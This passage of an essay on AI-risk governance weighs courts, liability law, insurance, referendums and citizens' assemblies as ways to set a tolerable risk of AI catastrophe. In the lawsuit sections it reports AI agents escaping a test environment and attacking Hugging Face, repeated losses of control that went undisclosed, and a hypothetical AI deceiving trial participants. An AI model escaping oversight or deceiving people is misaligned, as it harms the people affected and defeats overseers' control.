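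**Evidence for the estimate.** The agency assumed that 20 groups a year would attempt an attack and that the model would raise each group's chance of success by 10 in a million, which gives an added risk of 2 in 10,000 a year. It can support the increase in each group's chance with laboratory tests, but the number of groups is expert opinion. If experts' estimates range from 5 groups to 80, the added risk could be between 0.5 and 8 in 10,000, so the model might be within the limit.

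Under the reasoning in the Benzene case, the agency would have to show that the added risk was more likely than not to exceed the limit, but not that a catastrophe was likely. It could favour the higher estimates if reputable experts supported them, and a judge who followed Baltimore Gas would probably defer to it. Its case would be weaker if it had relied on one expert or hidden the disagreement.

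Congress could make the agency's task easier by shifting the burden of proof to developers. Stevens noted that Congress had required pesticide manufacturers to show that their products were safe. If an AI law did the same, inconclusive evidence would count against the developer.

**Reasons for the level.** The judge would expect an agency that set a limit of 1 in 10,000 to explain why it had not chosen 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but would not ask whether the limit was right. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result in the Benzene case, objected that OSHA had declared the costs of its standard justified without explaining how it knew. An AI agency could compare the deaths a stricter limit might prevent with the benefits it would delay. It could also cite the Dutch flood standards, but it would then have to explain why a level of risk that people accept from flooding suits a risk that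 companies create for profit. It would need to give its reasons when it set the limit, because American courts judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time.

Whether a court suspends a limit during a lawsuit could matter as much as its final ruling. In 1977 an appeals court suspended an emergency limit on benzene two days before it was due to take effect. A developer can release a model within weeks, as OpenAI did with Astra, so even a short suspension could allow a release before the court had decided whether the model was too dangerous. If the law required an agency's permission for each release, the developer would have to wait instead.

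People who want a stricter limit would find it harder to sue than developers would. In an American federal court they must show that they face a concrete and imminent injury of their own, which is difficult when the risk is small and spread across the whole population. The farmer at Kalkar, by contrast, could point to a reactor within a mile of his land. A developer that is not allowed to sell its model can easily show an injury. Lawsuits may therefore do more to loosen an agency's tolerance than to tighten it. If the agency never sets one, judges will rarely order it to unless the statute imposes a definite duty, such as a deadline.

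## Courts deciding on liability and injunctions

When someone sues a developer directly, the court has to decide for itself how much risk is too much, because it has no agency limit to review. It can order the company to stop before an accident happens, or decide afterward whether the company took enough care.

### Negligence as a tolerance

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and harms someone as a result. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. Nobody was on board to call for help, because the man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner owes the precaution if:

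B < P × L

Suppose delaying a model to repair a safeguard would cost its developer $500 million and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The delay would avert an expected loss of $1 billion, so reasonable care requires it.

The formula doesn't set a maximum risk. If the same delay cost $2 billion, the developer could lawfully run the 1-in-1,000 risk, and the victims of a disaster would get no compensation for its decision not to wait. Van Dantzig reasoned about Dutch dikes in much the same way, but he did so in advance and produced a figure that others could dispute. American judges usually just ask jurors what a reasonable person would have done. Jurors don't have to state a probability, and one jury may excuse a risk that another condemns.

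A developer can't escape liability just by showing that it did what its competitors do. In 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so their captains missed weather warnings that sent other tugs into shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held the two tugs' owners liable. He reasoned that radios were cheap and that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt them, so "courts must in the end say what is required."

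A developer that followed its own safety framework could still be found liable. The framework would be evidence of care, but a jury could find it too lenient. California can't make that judgment when it enforces SB 53. A developer that broke its framework would be in a worse position, because it had skipped a precaution it called necessary. Companies therefore have a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them in vague terms.

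A plaintiff still has to name a precaution that would have prevented the harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that not building the system doesn't count as a precaution under current law. The delay in the example would count only if the plaintiff could show what the developer would have fixed during it. If nobody knows how to make a model safe, negligence law may require very little of the company that releases it.

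Weil therefore favours strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and could extend it to training and releasing AI systems that nobody can reliably control.

### Companies that cannot pay

Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it has. Suppose the developer in the example could pay at most $200 billion. Its expected liability for the disaster is then 1/1,000 × $200 billion, or $200 million, which is less than the $500 million cost of the delay. The law requires the delay, but the company would save money by taking the risk. Delay would be cheaper only if the company could pay more than $500 billion.

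Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) cites the economist Steven Shavell's point that people disregard any liability beyond their assets. A developer with $200 billion in assets would lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $200 billion one.

Because $200 billion is everything the company has, the calculation already includes the prospect of bankruptcy, which a reader of Weil's summary said would be enough to deter a company. Executives also care about their reputations and their own lives, which may make them more careful than the calculation implies.

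Insurance could increase the amount available, though perhaps not by enough. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

### Charging for a disaster in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for uninsurable risks before a disaster happens. Courts would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, in lawsuits over smaller accidents with similar causes. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The same tendency to deceive might have led to a catastrophe, so the jury would also make the company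 pay for that risk.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (Cp/Ct) × (Ep/Ea)

- N is the expected harm for which nobody could ever collect compensation.
- Cp is the plaintiff's own loss, and Ct is the total expected loss that courts could compensate.
- Ep measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and Ea is the average of this for all the injuries.

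In the example of the delayed model, victims could never collect $800 billion of a $1 trillion loss, so N is 1/1,000 × $800 billion, or $800 million. If the smaller accident is certain to happen, a patient who suffered a quarter of its losses would receive $200 million in punitive damages, or $100 million if preventing that kind of injury did only half as much as average to reduce the larger risk. The $800 million in punitive damages and the $200 million of expected liability for the disaster itself would add up to the full $1 billion, so the company would choose the delay.

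If the smaller accident had only a 1-in-10 chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be ten times as high, or $8 billion, to have the same effect. At 1 in 1,000, they would have to be $800 billion, which the company couldn't pay. Weil concedes that the scheme would work badly if companies expected few such warnings.

Basing punitive damages on harm that never happened would also require a change in the law. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for using them this way. The US Supreme Court has said that they should seldom exceed nine times the compensation. If the patients lost $10 million between them, punitive damages of $800 million would be 80 times their compensation. The Court has also said that juries may not use punitive damages to punish harm to people outside the case. Weil thinks a legislature is more likely than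 a court to make the change.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that courts could find accidents closely enough related to a catastrophe, or estimate the connection consistently. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000 would set N at $800,000 instead of $800 million. Trout adds that a company facing such unpredictable awards might prefer to spend its money on lawyers. It might also eliminate the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger and wants the formula to give heavy weight to Ep, so that a company gains little from precautions that prevent only small accidents.

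Trout proposes that the government instead insure developers and charge them a fee for each training run, based on a survey of experts. Nuclear power offers a precedent but a poor model for pricing, because the US government based each plant's fee on its power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully.

Weil also wants to require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could then proceed only if an insurer agreed to cover it, so insurers would set part of the tolerance. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks the best insurer would be specialised and ideally owned by the developers it covers, but would probably not appear without a government mandate. Each owner would have a financial reason to watch the others. However, developers would again be judging their own industry's risk, and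 they would still pay only for losses up to the insurer's limit.

### The suit against the Large Hadron Collider

Courts award damages after the harm is done, and nobody could pay for a catastrophe. To prevent one, a court has to act beforehand by issuing an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop. Since 2008, anyone seeking a preliminary injunction in an American federal court has had to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A plaintiff who could show only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths would have trouble meeting that standard.

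In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, until someone had reviewed its safety further. They feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe, because the environmental law the plaintiffs relied on applied to major actions by the US government, which had paid less than a tenth of the cost and didn't control the machine. An appeals court agreed in 2010 that the case could not proceed and described Wagner's fear as speculative.

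In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson asked what a judge should have done if the case had gone ahead. Multiplying probability by loss, as in the Hand formula, gives an unhelpful answer. Even a 1-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone alive in 2008 amounts to about seven expected deaths, and far more if the total includes future generations. A judge who treated the loss as infinite would have to stop any experiment that somebody could imagine ending the world.

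Since a judge can't settle the physics either, Johnson suggested examining the people and methods behind the safety assurances. A judge could ask whether the underlying theory might be wrong, and whether the scientists had made errors, had been too ready to believe good news, or had an interest in the answer. Johnson noted that the collider's defenders had changed their argument more than once as new theories undermined earlier ones, and that many of them worked in the field whose largest experiment was at stake.

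This approach lets a judge decide how far to trust an estimate, but not how much risk to accept. It would still be useful for AI because a judge could compare a developer's past assurances with what its models later did.

In 2010, Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint that the Large Hadron Collider could destroy the Earth. The court wanted a coherent account of how the disaster would happen, and warned that otherwise people could block any research by alleging a large enough catastrophe. A plaintiff worried about AI agents escaping control could meet that demand more easily, because some agents have already done so.

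### Japanese judges and nuclear reactors

Japanese courts have shut down reactors that the regulator had approved. In March 2016 a district court in Otsu ordered Kansai Electric to stop two reactors at Takahama, one of which was running. Twenty-nine residents of the neighbouring prefecture had asked for the order. The court ruled that the company had to show the reactors were safe, since the company had the information, and found that it had not explained its earthquake precautions well enough. A higher court in Osaka lifted the order a year later after finding the regulator's standards reasonable.

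In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court ordered a reactor at Ikata to stay shut because of Mount Aso, a volcano about 130 kilometres away. Under the regulator's own guide, a site was unsuitable unless the chance of volcanic flows reaching it was small enough, and the judges thought the company had not shown that it was.

Other judges of the same court lifted the order in September 2018. They reasoned that society accepts the risk of an enormous eruption unless there is good evidence that one may come, since the government makes no specific plans for it and most people don't object. Courts rarely say so openly what risks they think the public tolerates. But the lack of objection is weak evidence of consent, because people who ignore a volcano have not necessarily agreed to a reactor near it. The court stopped the reactor again in 2020 and let it restart in 2021.

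The Takahama and Ikata orders show that judges can stop a dangerous activity quickly, but how much risk is tolerated may depend on which judges hear the case. The judges who reversed both orders relied partly on a regulator's approval. An American judge asked to stop an AI model would have no such approval to rely on.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

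The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI:

- deliberately left out safeguards during testing that it applies to its public models;
- ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped the test environment;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later;
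- broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept its tests under control.

The state makes two main legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by engaging in unlawful practices and misleading the public about safety. The second is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights the community shares. The first claim largely concerns whether OpenAI followed the law and kept its own promises. The second could lead a judge to set a tolerance, because deciding whether an interference is unreasonable involves weighing the harm against the activity's social value.

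Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, repay money it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, for every violation of the competition law. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled users. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either sum.

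*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. This resembles the tug owners' defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, and it shouldn't succeed on its own if the whole industry's precautions are too weak. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. As of early December, the case was at its first stage, with no reported ruling on the allegations.

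Two other lawsuits ask for broader orders. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and on 28 September it asked a state court to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models the week before (Downing 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*). The motion was still pending in mid-November.

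On 12 November four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or releasing any new models. They rely heavily on the executives' own statements, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". To sue under California's competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The non-profits say they had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the non-profits may get further than Wagner did.

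A complete halt would be hard for a judge to justify, because it would also stop models that pose little danger. Florida's request is narrower, but someone would still have to decide which guardrails were good enough. If the judge left that decision to an outside evaluator without stating how much risk is acceptable, the evaluator would set the tolerance.

### Evidence, independence and delay

Lawsuits can bring out facts that companies would rather keep private. OpenAI acknowledged to Bonta's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The complaint alleges that OpenAI still answered subpoenas almost entirely with published material. If the case proceeds, a judge can order the company to hand over more and punish it for refusing. But Florida's motion uses OpenAI's own safety warnings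 as evidence against it, and companies that expect this may write less candid warnings.

Judges are also more independent than most of the other groups that could set the tolerance. They don't profit from a model's release or depend on developers for their next job, and a company can't persuade them in private meetings. But they rely on expert witnesses to explain the technology, and each side pays its own.

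Courts are usually slow, however. Hand decided the *T.J. Hooper* case four years after the storm, and the most capable AI models of four years ago were far weaker than today's. Judges can issue emergency orders much sooner, but with less evidence.

A ruling also binds only the parties to the case. If a judge ordered OpenAI to test its models more slowly, its competitors could carry on as before until someone sued them, though they might change their practices to avoid a similar suit. Courts also have no routine way to add up the risk from the whole industry.

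Compensation is weakest for the worst disasters. American courts mostly base damages for a death on what the surviving relatives lost, so a disaster that killed whole families could leave nobody to claim for them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) nevertheless gives liability the leading role, because liability makes companies pay for risks they impose on others. Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Their view fits catastrophic risk better under current law, since the threat of a lawsuit weakens once the possible loss exceeds what a company can pay. Liability already gives developers a reason to guard against smaller accidents, which they can afford to pay for.

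## Referendums, surveys and citizens' assemblies

Companies, agencies, legislatures and courts all decide how much danger other people will face. A government can also ask those people directly. It can survey them, which records what they think at the time, or hold a referendum, in which the voters decide. Or it can convene a mini-public, whose members study the question together before they give a verdict.

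### Worry and tolerance

Most people in the countries pollsters have studied are uneasy about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) covers five national US polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably accounts for some of the spread. In Australia, almost two-thirds of the 2,010 people polled for the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) thought AI was moving too fast. The campaign also wrote that most Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, although the figure it gives is 46%.

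These answers measure worry rather than tolerance. Someone who worries about AI may still accept a good deal of risk for its benefits. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message poll of 3,543 adults, 25% believed that AI presented a risk of human extinction within twenty years. This figure doesn't show how large they thought the risk was, or how large it would have to be before they wanted the government to step in.

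People can also think a disaster fairly likely without worrying much about it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,407 American adults in June 2023. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%, yet 68% said they worried about AI's effects in their daily lives "only a little bit" at most.

Researchers at the University of Queensland came closer to measuring tolerance. They surveyed 933 Australians for a technical report that the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates to November 2025. The main results appear in an article by one of the researchers, Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*:

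| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be | 94% expected it to be at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Delaying it by 50 years | A majority in favour |
| Accepting a 1% risk of catastrophe to solve climate change and live 20 years longer | Half refused |
| Trusting technology companies to ensure that AI is safe | 23% did |
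| Whether the government will regulate AI too little or too much | 74% worried about too little, 26% about too much |

The answer about aviation is hard to turn into a limit on catastrophes. Noetel writes that flying kills about 150 people a year and that AI, on forecasters' estimates, is at least 4,000 times riskier. This seems to compare average deaths per year, since 4,000 × 150 is 600,000, about as many as would die if five large airliners crashed every day. But an average of 150 deaths a year could mean a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 150,000 people, or a 1-in-a-million chance of one that kills 150 million. Few respondents can have had either in mind.

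The questions about delay and benefits are more useful because people had to choose between two outcomes. Even so, the 80% who would wait ten years to reduce the risk to 0.5% did not necessarily regard 0.5% as acceptable. The answers are also hard to reconcile. If everyone answered both questions, and the half who didn't refuse the 1% risk would have taken it, then at least 44% of the sample wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would also accept a 1-in-100 chance of catastrophe. The huge benefits described in the question about the 1% risk explain part of this inconsistency, but it also fits Fischhoff and colleagues' warning that people may have no settled preferences on new and complicated questions.

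The survey gives clearer evidence about who should decide. Only 23% of respondents trusted the companies that now set the tolerance, and most expected their government to be too lenient, which amounts to distrust of both. It is less clear what they would prefer. According to *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier 2026), polls can give only a broad idea of how people would judge particular proposals at different levels of government.

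### Two votes on nuclear power

Austria had finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, before holding a referendum on whether to start it. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the law that would have allowed the reactor to run, a margin of about 30,000 out of 3.2 million votes. The reactor never started, and that December parliament banned the use of nuclear fission to generate power. The ban is still in force.

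Some opposition supporters may have voted against the plant because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost. (He stayed, and won a bigger majority the next year.) The vote also did not establish how much risk Austrians would tolerate, because those who would have accepted a safer reactor had to vote no along with those who opposed any reactor.

Sweden held its referendum on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. Voters had three options:

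- **Line 1 (18.9%):** run up to twelve reactors, including those still under construction, and phase them out as jobs and the energy supply allowed.
- **Line 2 (39.1%):** do the same, but with more energy saving and public ownership of major power plants.
- **Line 3 (38.7%):** build no more, and close the six reactors then running within ten years.

All three options in Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power would eventually phase it out, so a voter who wanted to keep building reactors after the twelfth could only cast a blank ballot. Politicians could describe the result as 58% in favour of running twelve reactors or almost 97% in favour of giving up nuclear power. The referendum was advisory, and parliament afterwards set 2010 as the date for closing the last reactor. By 2010 only two of the twelve had closed, and parliament voted that year to let companies replace the old ones, six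 of which are still running.

The Austrian vote had a lasting effect because voters were deciding whether one particular law should take effect. Voters could decide on an AI tolerance in the same way if a legislature wrote a limit, such as a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, into a bill and held a referendum on it. They could hardly vote on each model, since a national ballot takes months to organise.

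### How a mini-public works

The organisers of a mini-public usually hold two lotteries. They first invite thousands of people at random, then draw a group from those who accept so that it matches the population in age, sex, region and often education. Retired people, for example, accept more often than young parents, and the second draw corrects for this. It doesn't fully correct for the fact that people interested in the subject are more likely to accept.

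People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can be very unlike everyone else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a talk at Harvard University. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% range. AI researchers who were asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, although the wording and format of the questions also differed. Choosing participants by lottery reduces self-selection, and organisers can reduce it further by paying participants and by not revealing the subject until people have agreed to come.

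Before the group meets, someone has to give it a mandate that sets out the question it must answer and what will happen to its verdict. The members then read a briefing, question experts from opposing sides and discuss the material at small tables, where facilitators keep confident speakers from dominating. At the end, the members vote, write a report or do both.

Supporters think this process suits questions of value. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that experts can establish what is possible but the public has to deliberate to work out what is desirable.

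### South Korea and South Australia

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to stop construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Builders had already completed more than a quarter of the work. His government suspended construction and promised to follow the verdict of a mini-public. An independent committee, chaired by a former Supreme Court judge, surveyed about 20,000 people and drew 500 of those willing to take part, matching them to the population by age, sex, region and opinion of the reactors. The participants studied for about a month, then met for three days in October, and 471 completed the process.

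| | First survey | Start of the final meeting | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 59.5% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 30.7% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | Not an option |

Both sides gained support as the undecided made up their minds, but the side that wanted to resume construction gained nearly twice as much. Support for resuming grew fastest among people in their twenties and thirties. The committee put the margin of error at 3.6 percentage points, so the 19-point lead was much too large to be due to chance.

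The cabinet resumed construction within days, although Moon had campaigned to stop it. On a broader question, 53% of the panel wanted South Korea to rely less on nuclear power. The government cited this result when it cancelled its plans for further reactors. The next president reversed that policy.

South Australia's government convened two citizens' juries in 2016 to consider whether the state should store nuclear waste from other countries. A royal commission had recommended the idea and expected it to earn the state a great deal of money. The first jury, of about 50 people, chose the issues for public discussion. The second, of about 350, considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue the plan. In November two-thirds of its members said the state should not pursue it under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to carry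 out the project, and objected that Aboriginal people had not consented.

The premier, Jay Weatherill, did not accept this as final. He proposed a referendum, to be held only if the main parties agreed to continue. The opposition had already withdrawn its support, and in 2017 Weatherill declared the plan dead. The government ended up doing what the jury wanted, but it's hard to tell how much the jury influenced that outcome.

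The Korean panel sided with the nuclear industry against an elected president, and the Australian jury rejected a project its government had favoured, so these mini-publics did not just endorse what their conveners wanted. Neither group stated what probability of an accident it would tolerate. Each decided on a specific project, and any tolerance was only implied.

### What AI developers have asked the public

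Public exercises on AI have not set a risk level either. The one most relevant to catastrophic risk was a 2023 project by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, with OpenAI. According to the Citizens Foundation (2023), 1,000 demographically representative Americans took part over two weeks. They compared pairs of statements about what they would want to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public", choosing the more important statement in each pair. Software combined their choices into one ranking of 136 statements. Participants had written 44 of these, including all of the top five.

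The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also feared misuse and excessive reliance on technology that nobody understands. The project's recommendations included tests for overreliance and closer monitoring of models after release.

A ranking like this can help a developer decide which danger to deal with first, but not whether a danger is small enough to ignore. The exercise was closer to a survey than to a mini-public, since people compared statements online instead of questioning witnesses and arguing with one another. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* says OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which suggests that the company promised to listen to the results but not to follow them.

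Other exercises dealt with how AI or online services should behave:

| Convener | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Harassment in virtual reality |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model's behaviour |
| Meta, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | How chatbots should treat users |
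| Taiwan's government, 2024 | 447 people | Scams that use AI-generated images of celebrities |

Only Taiwan's exercise led to legislation, which had support from several parties. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random phone numbers and drew the participants by lot from the thousands who volunteered. They proposed, for example, that online platforms should pay for losses from deepfake advertisements, and 85% of the participants supported the final measures.

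The companies' exercises had less effect. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, describes Anthropic's in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the principles the public had written and found it less biased in some respects than the standard version. But when the company published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, a small internal team had written it, with advice from a few outside experts and from Claude. Landemore advised OpenAI on a 2023 programme that paid ten teams to develop ways of consulting the public. In her view, the programme never came close to what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done.

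### A global assembly

In September 2026 Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital affairs minister, proposed a citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI worldwide. Its members would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Outside evaluators would check whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace. Landemore and Tang think a joint slowdown needs a trusted witness, and the assembly would serve as one.

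Landemore and Tang have developed this idea over several years. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for governing AI through randomly selected citizens. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalled that she and the philosopher John Tasioulas had suggested a worldwide assembly that could replace the appointed members of OpenAI's board or sit beside them. This would have given ordinary people direct power over OpenAI but not over its competitors.

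Landemore's August essay describes how a worldwide consultation might proceed if time is short:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This could produce a draft set of principles within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online, with AI systems as facilitators.
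3. Countries hold their own assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, then approves, amends or replaces the text.

The main attraction of the first stage is its speed. Its main weakness is that the companies that would have to obey the principles would also own the systems that collected and summarised people's views. Landemore admits that such systems are not neutral, and cites an *Economist* investigation of 25 leading models, some of which were more secular or more individualistic than any society in a survey of 88 countries. The later stages would let people correct this, but a disaster or a new generation of models might come first.

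None of Landemore's three questions is about how much risk to accept. People might well agree that AI should never help build a biological weapon, but a company could accept that principle and still release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so. A global assembly would need a narrower mandate to set a tolerance.

In 2021 a group of organisations used a lottery to choose the members of a global assembly on climate change. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* cites the assembly as an early example of deliberation on world problems. The organisers picked 100 places at random, weighted by population, asked local groups to recruit several candidates in each, and then drew the 100 members from those candidates. The members presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference, but governments had no duty to respond to it.

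A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, is trying to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments. Its supporters include Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and the organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched its main report around events in Geneva in July 2026 and sent recommendations for the next dialogue later that month. A summary from the Social Science Research Council identifies that dialogue and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as the campaign's best opportunities. In September the campaign was still designing a toolkit for local assemblies, so it was not yet close to influencing a decision about risk.

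### Can ordinary people judge small probabilities?

How a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of risk. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to describe the likelihood of extinction from AI in words, and estimated that 66% of the population considered it "not at all likely". Two months later it asked for a percentage. The median answer was 15%, the average was 26%, and the most common was about 1%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two months, so most of the difference probably came from the format. Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer with a probability may not fully understand what it implies.

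The way experts present a risk also affects how alarming people find it. Noetel reports that skilled forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% or more. Spread evenly over 75 years, a 2% risk is about 1 in 3,700 a year. Many people would find the annual figure less alarming, even though the risk is the same.

This is a strong reason not to take a tolerance directly from a poll. It is a weaker objection to mini-publics, because their members can hear a risk described in several ways and ask what the numbers mean. The Korean panel's average score on eight factual questions about nuclear power rose from 2.8 to 6.0 as its members studied the subject. However, they did not have to judge the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is harder than learning facts.

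An assembly could choose between possible futures without having to come up with a number itself. Suppose analysts estimated that the yearly chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if AI developers proceeded at full speed, 1 in 10,000 if they delayed new models by two years, and 1 in 100,000 if they delayed them by eight (the figures are invented). Members could choose among these options much as the Queensland respondents did, but with time to ask what people would lose because of the delay. They would still depend on the analysts' estimates, and experts also have trouble with such numbers. The AI researchers whose median estimate of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% had a mean estimate of 16.2%, because some of them gave much higher answers than the rest.

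### Who chooses the question?

Whoever writes the question can exclude an answer before anyone votes, as Sweden's parties did when they left out the option of building more reactors. With AI, the organisers could ask which safeguards a company should adopt before releasing a model, without letting participants consider whether it should release the model at all. They could also influence the result by choosing the witnesses or offering an unattractive alternative.

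Organisers can give up some of this control. South Australia let its first jury choose the issues, and its question to the second jury included the words "if any", which allowed a complete refusal. South Korea put an independent committee in charge instead of a ministry. In the OpenAI exercise, participants wrote the top five statements, which a fixed list would have excluded. An AI developer that convened an assembly could let an outside body choose the question and witnesses, and let members add options.

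Legislatures and agencies also control their agendas, often with less scrutiny. But a citizens' assembly is small and meets for only a few weekends, so it has less chance than a parliament to notice that something is missing from its agenda.

### Who counts as the public?

Only Austrians could vote on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, though an accident might also have harmed people across the border. The mismatch would be much greater with AI, because a catastrophe could kill people anywhere in the world.

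One answer is to choose an assembly by global lottery. If it had 100 members, with seats in proportion to population, about four would be American and about 35 would come from India and China. The US government seems very unlikely to let such a group decide what American companies may sell. The Chinese government might object just as strongly to citizens it had not chosen.

Proportional selection can also give too little weight to people who face an unusually high risk. Aboriginal people make up roughly 2% of South Australia's population, so a proportional draw would have put about seven of them on a jury of 350. Yet the waste might have gone to land that mattered deeply to them. The jury took their lack of consent seriously, but it might not have. This problem is smaller for a catastrophe that would threaten nearly everyone.

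Most people will never be invited to a citizens' assembly. Tang argued in a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs that random groups of 1,000 or 10,000 people tend to reach the same conclusions, so the smaller group is enough. But people who weren't selected may see no reason to accept the result, so Tang wants other ways for them to take part. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further and argues that research on AI and democracy should focus less on temporary assemblies and more on the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A campaign, union or party can keep pressing a company for years after an assembly ends.

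### A verdict that nobody has to follow

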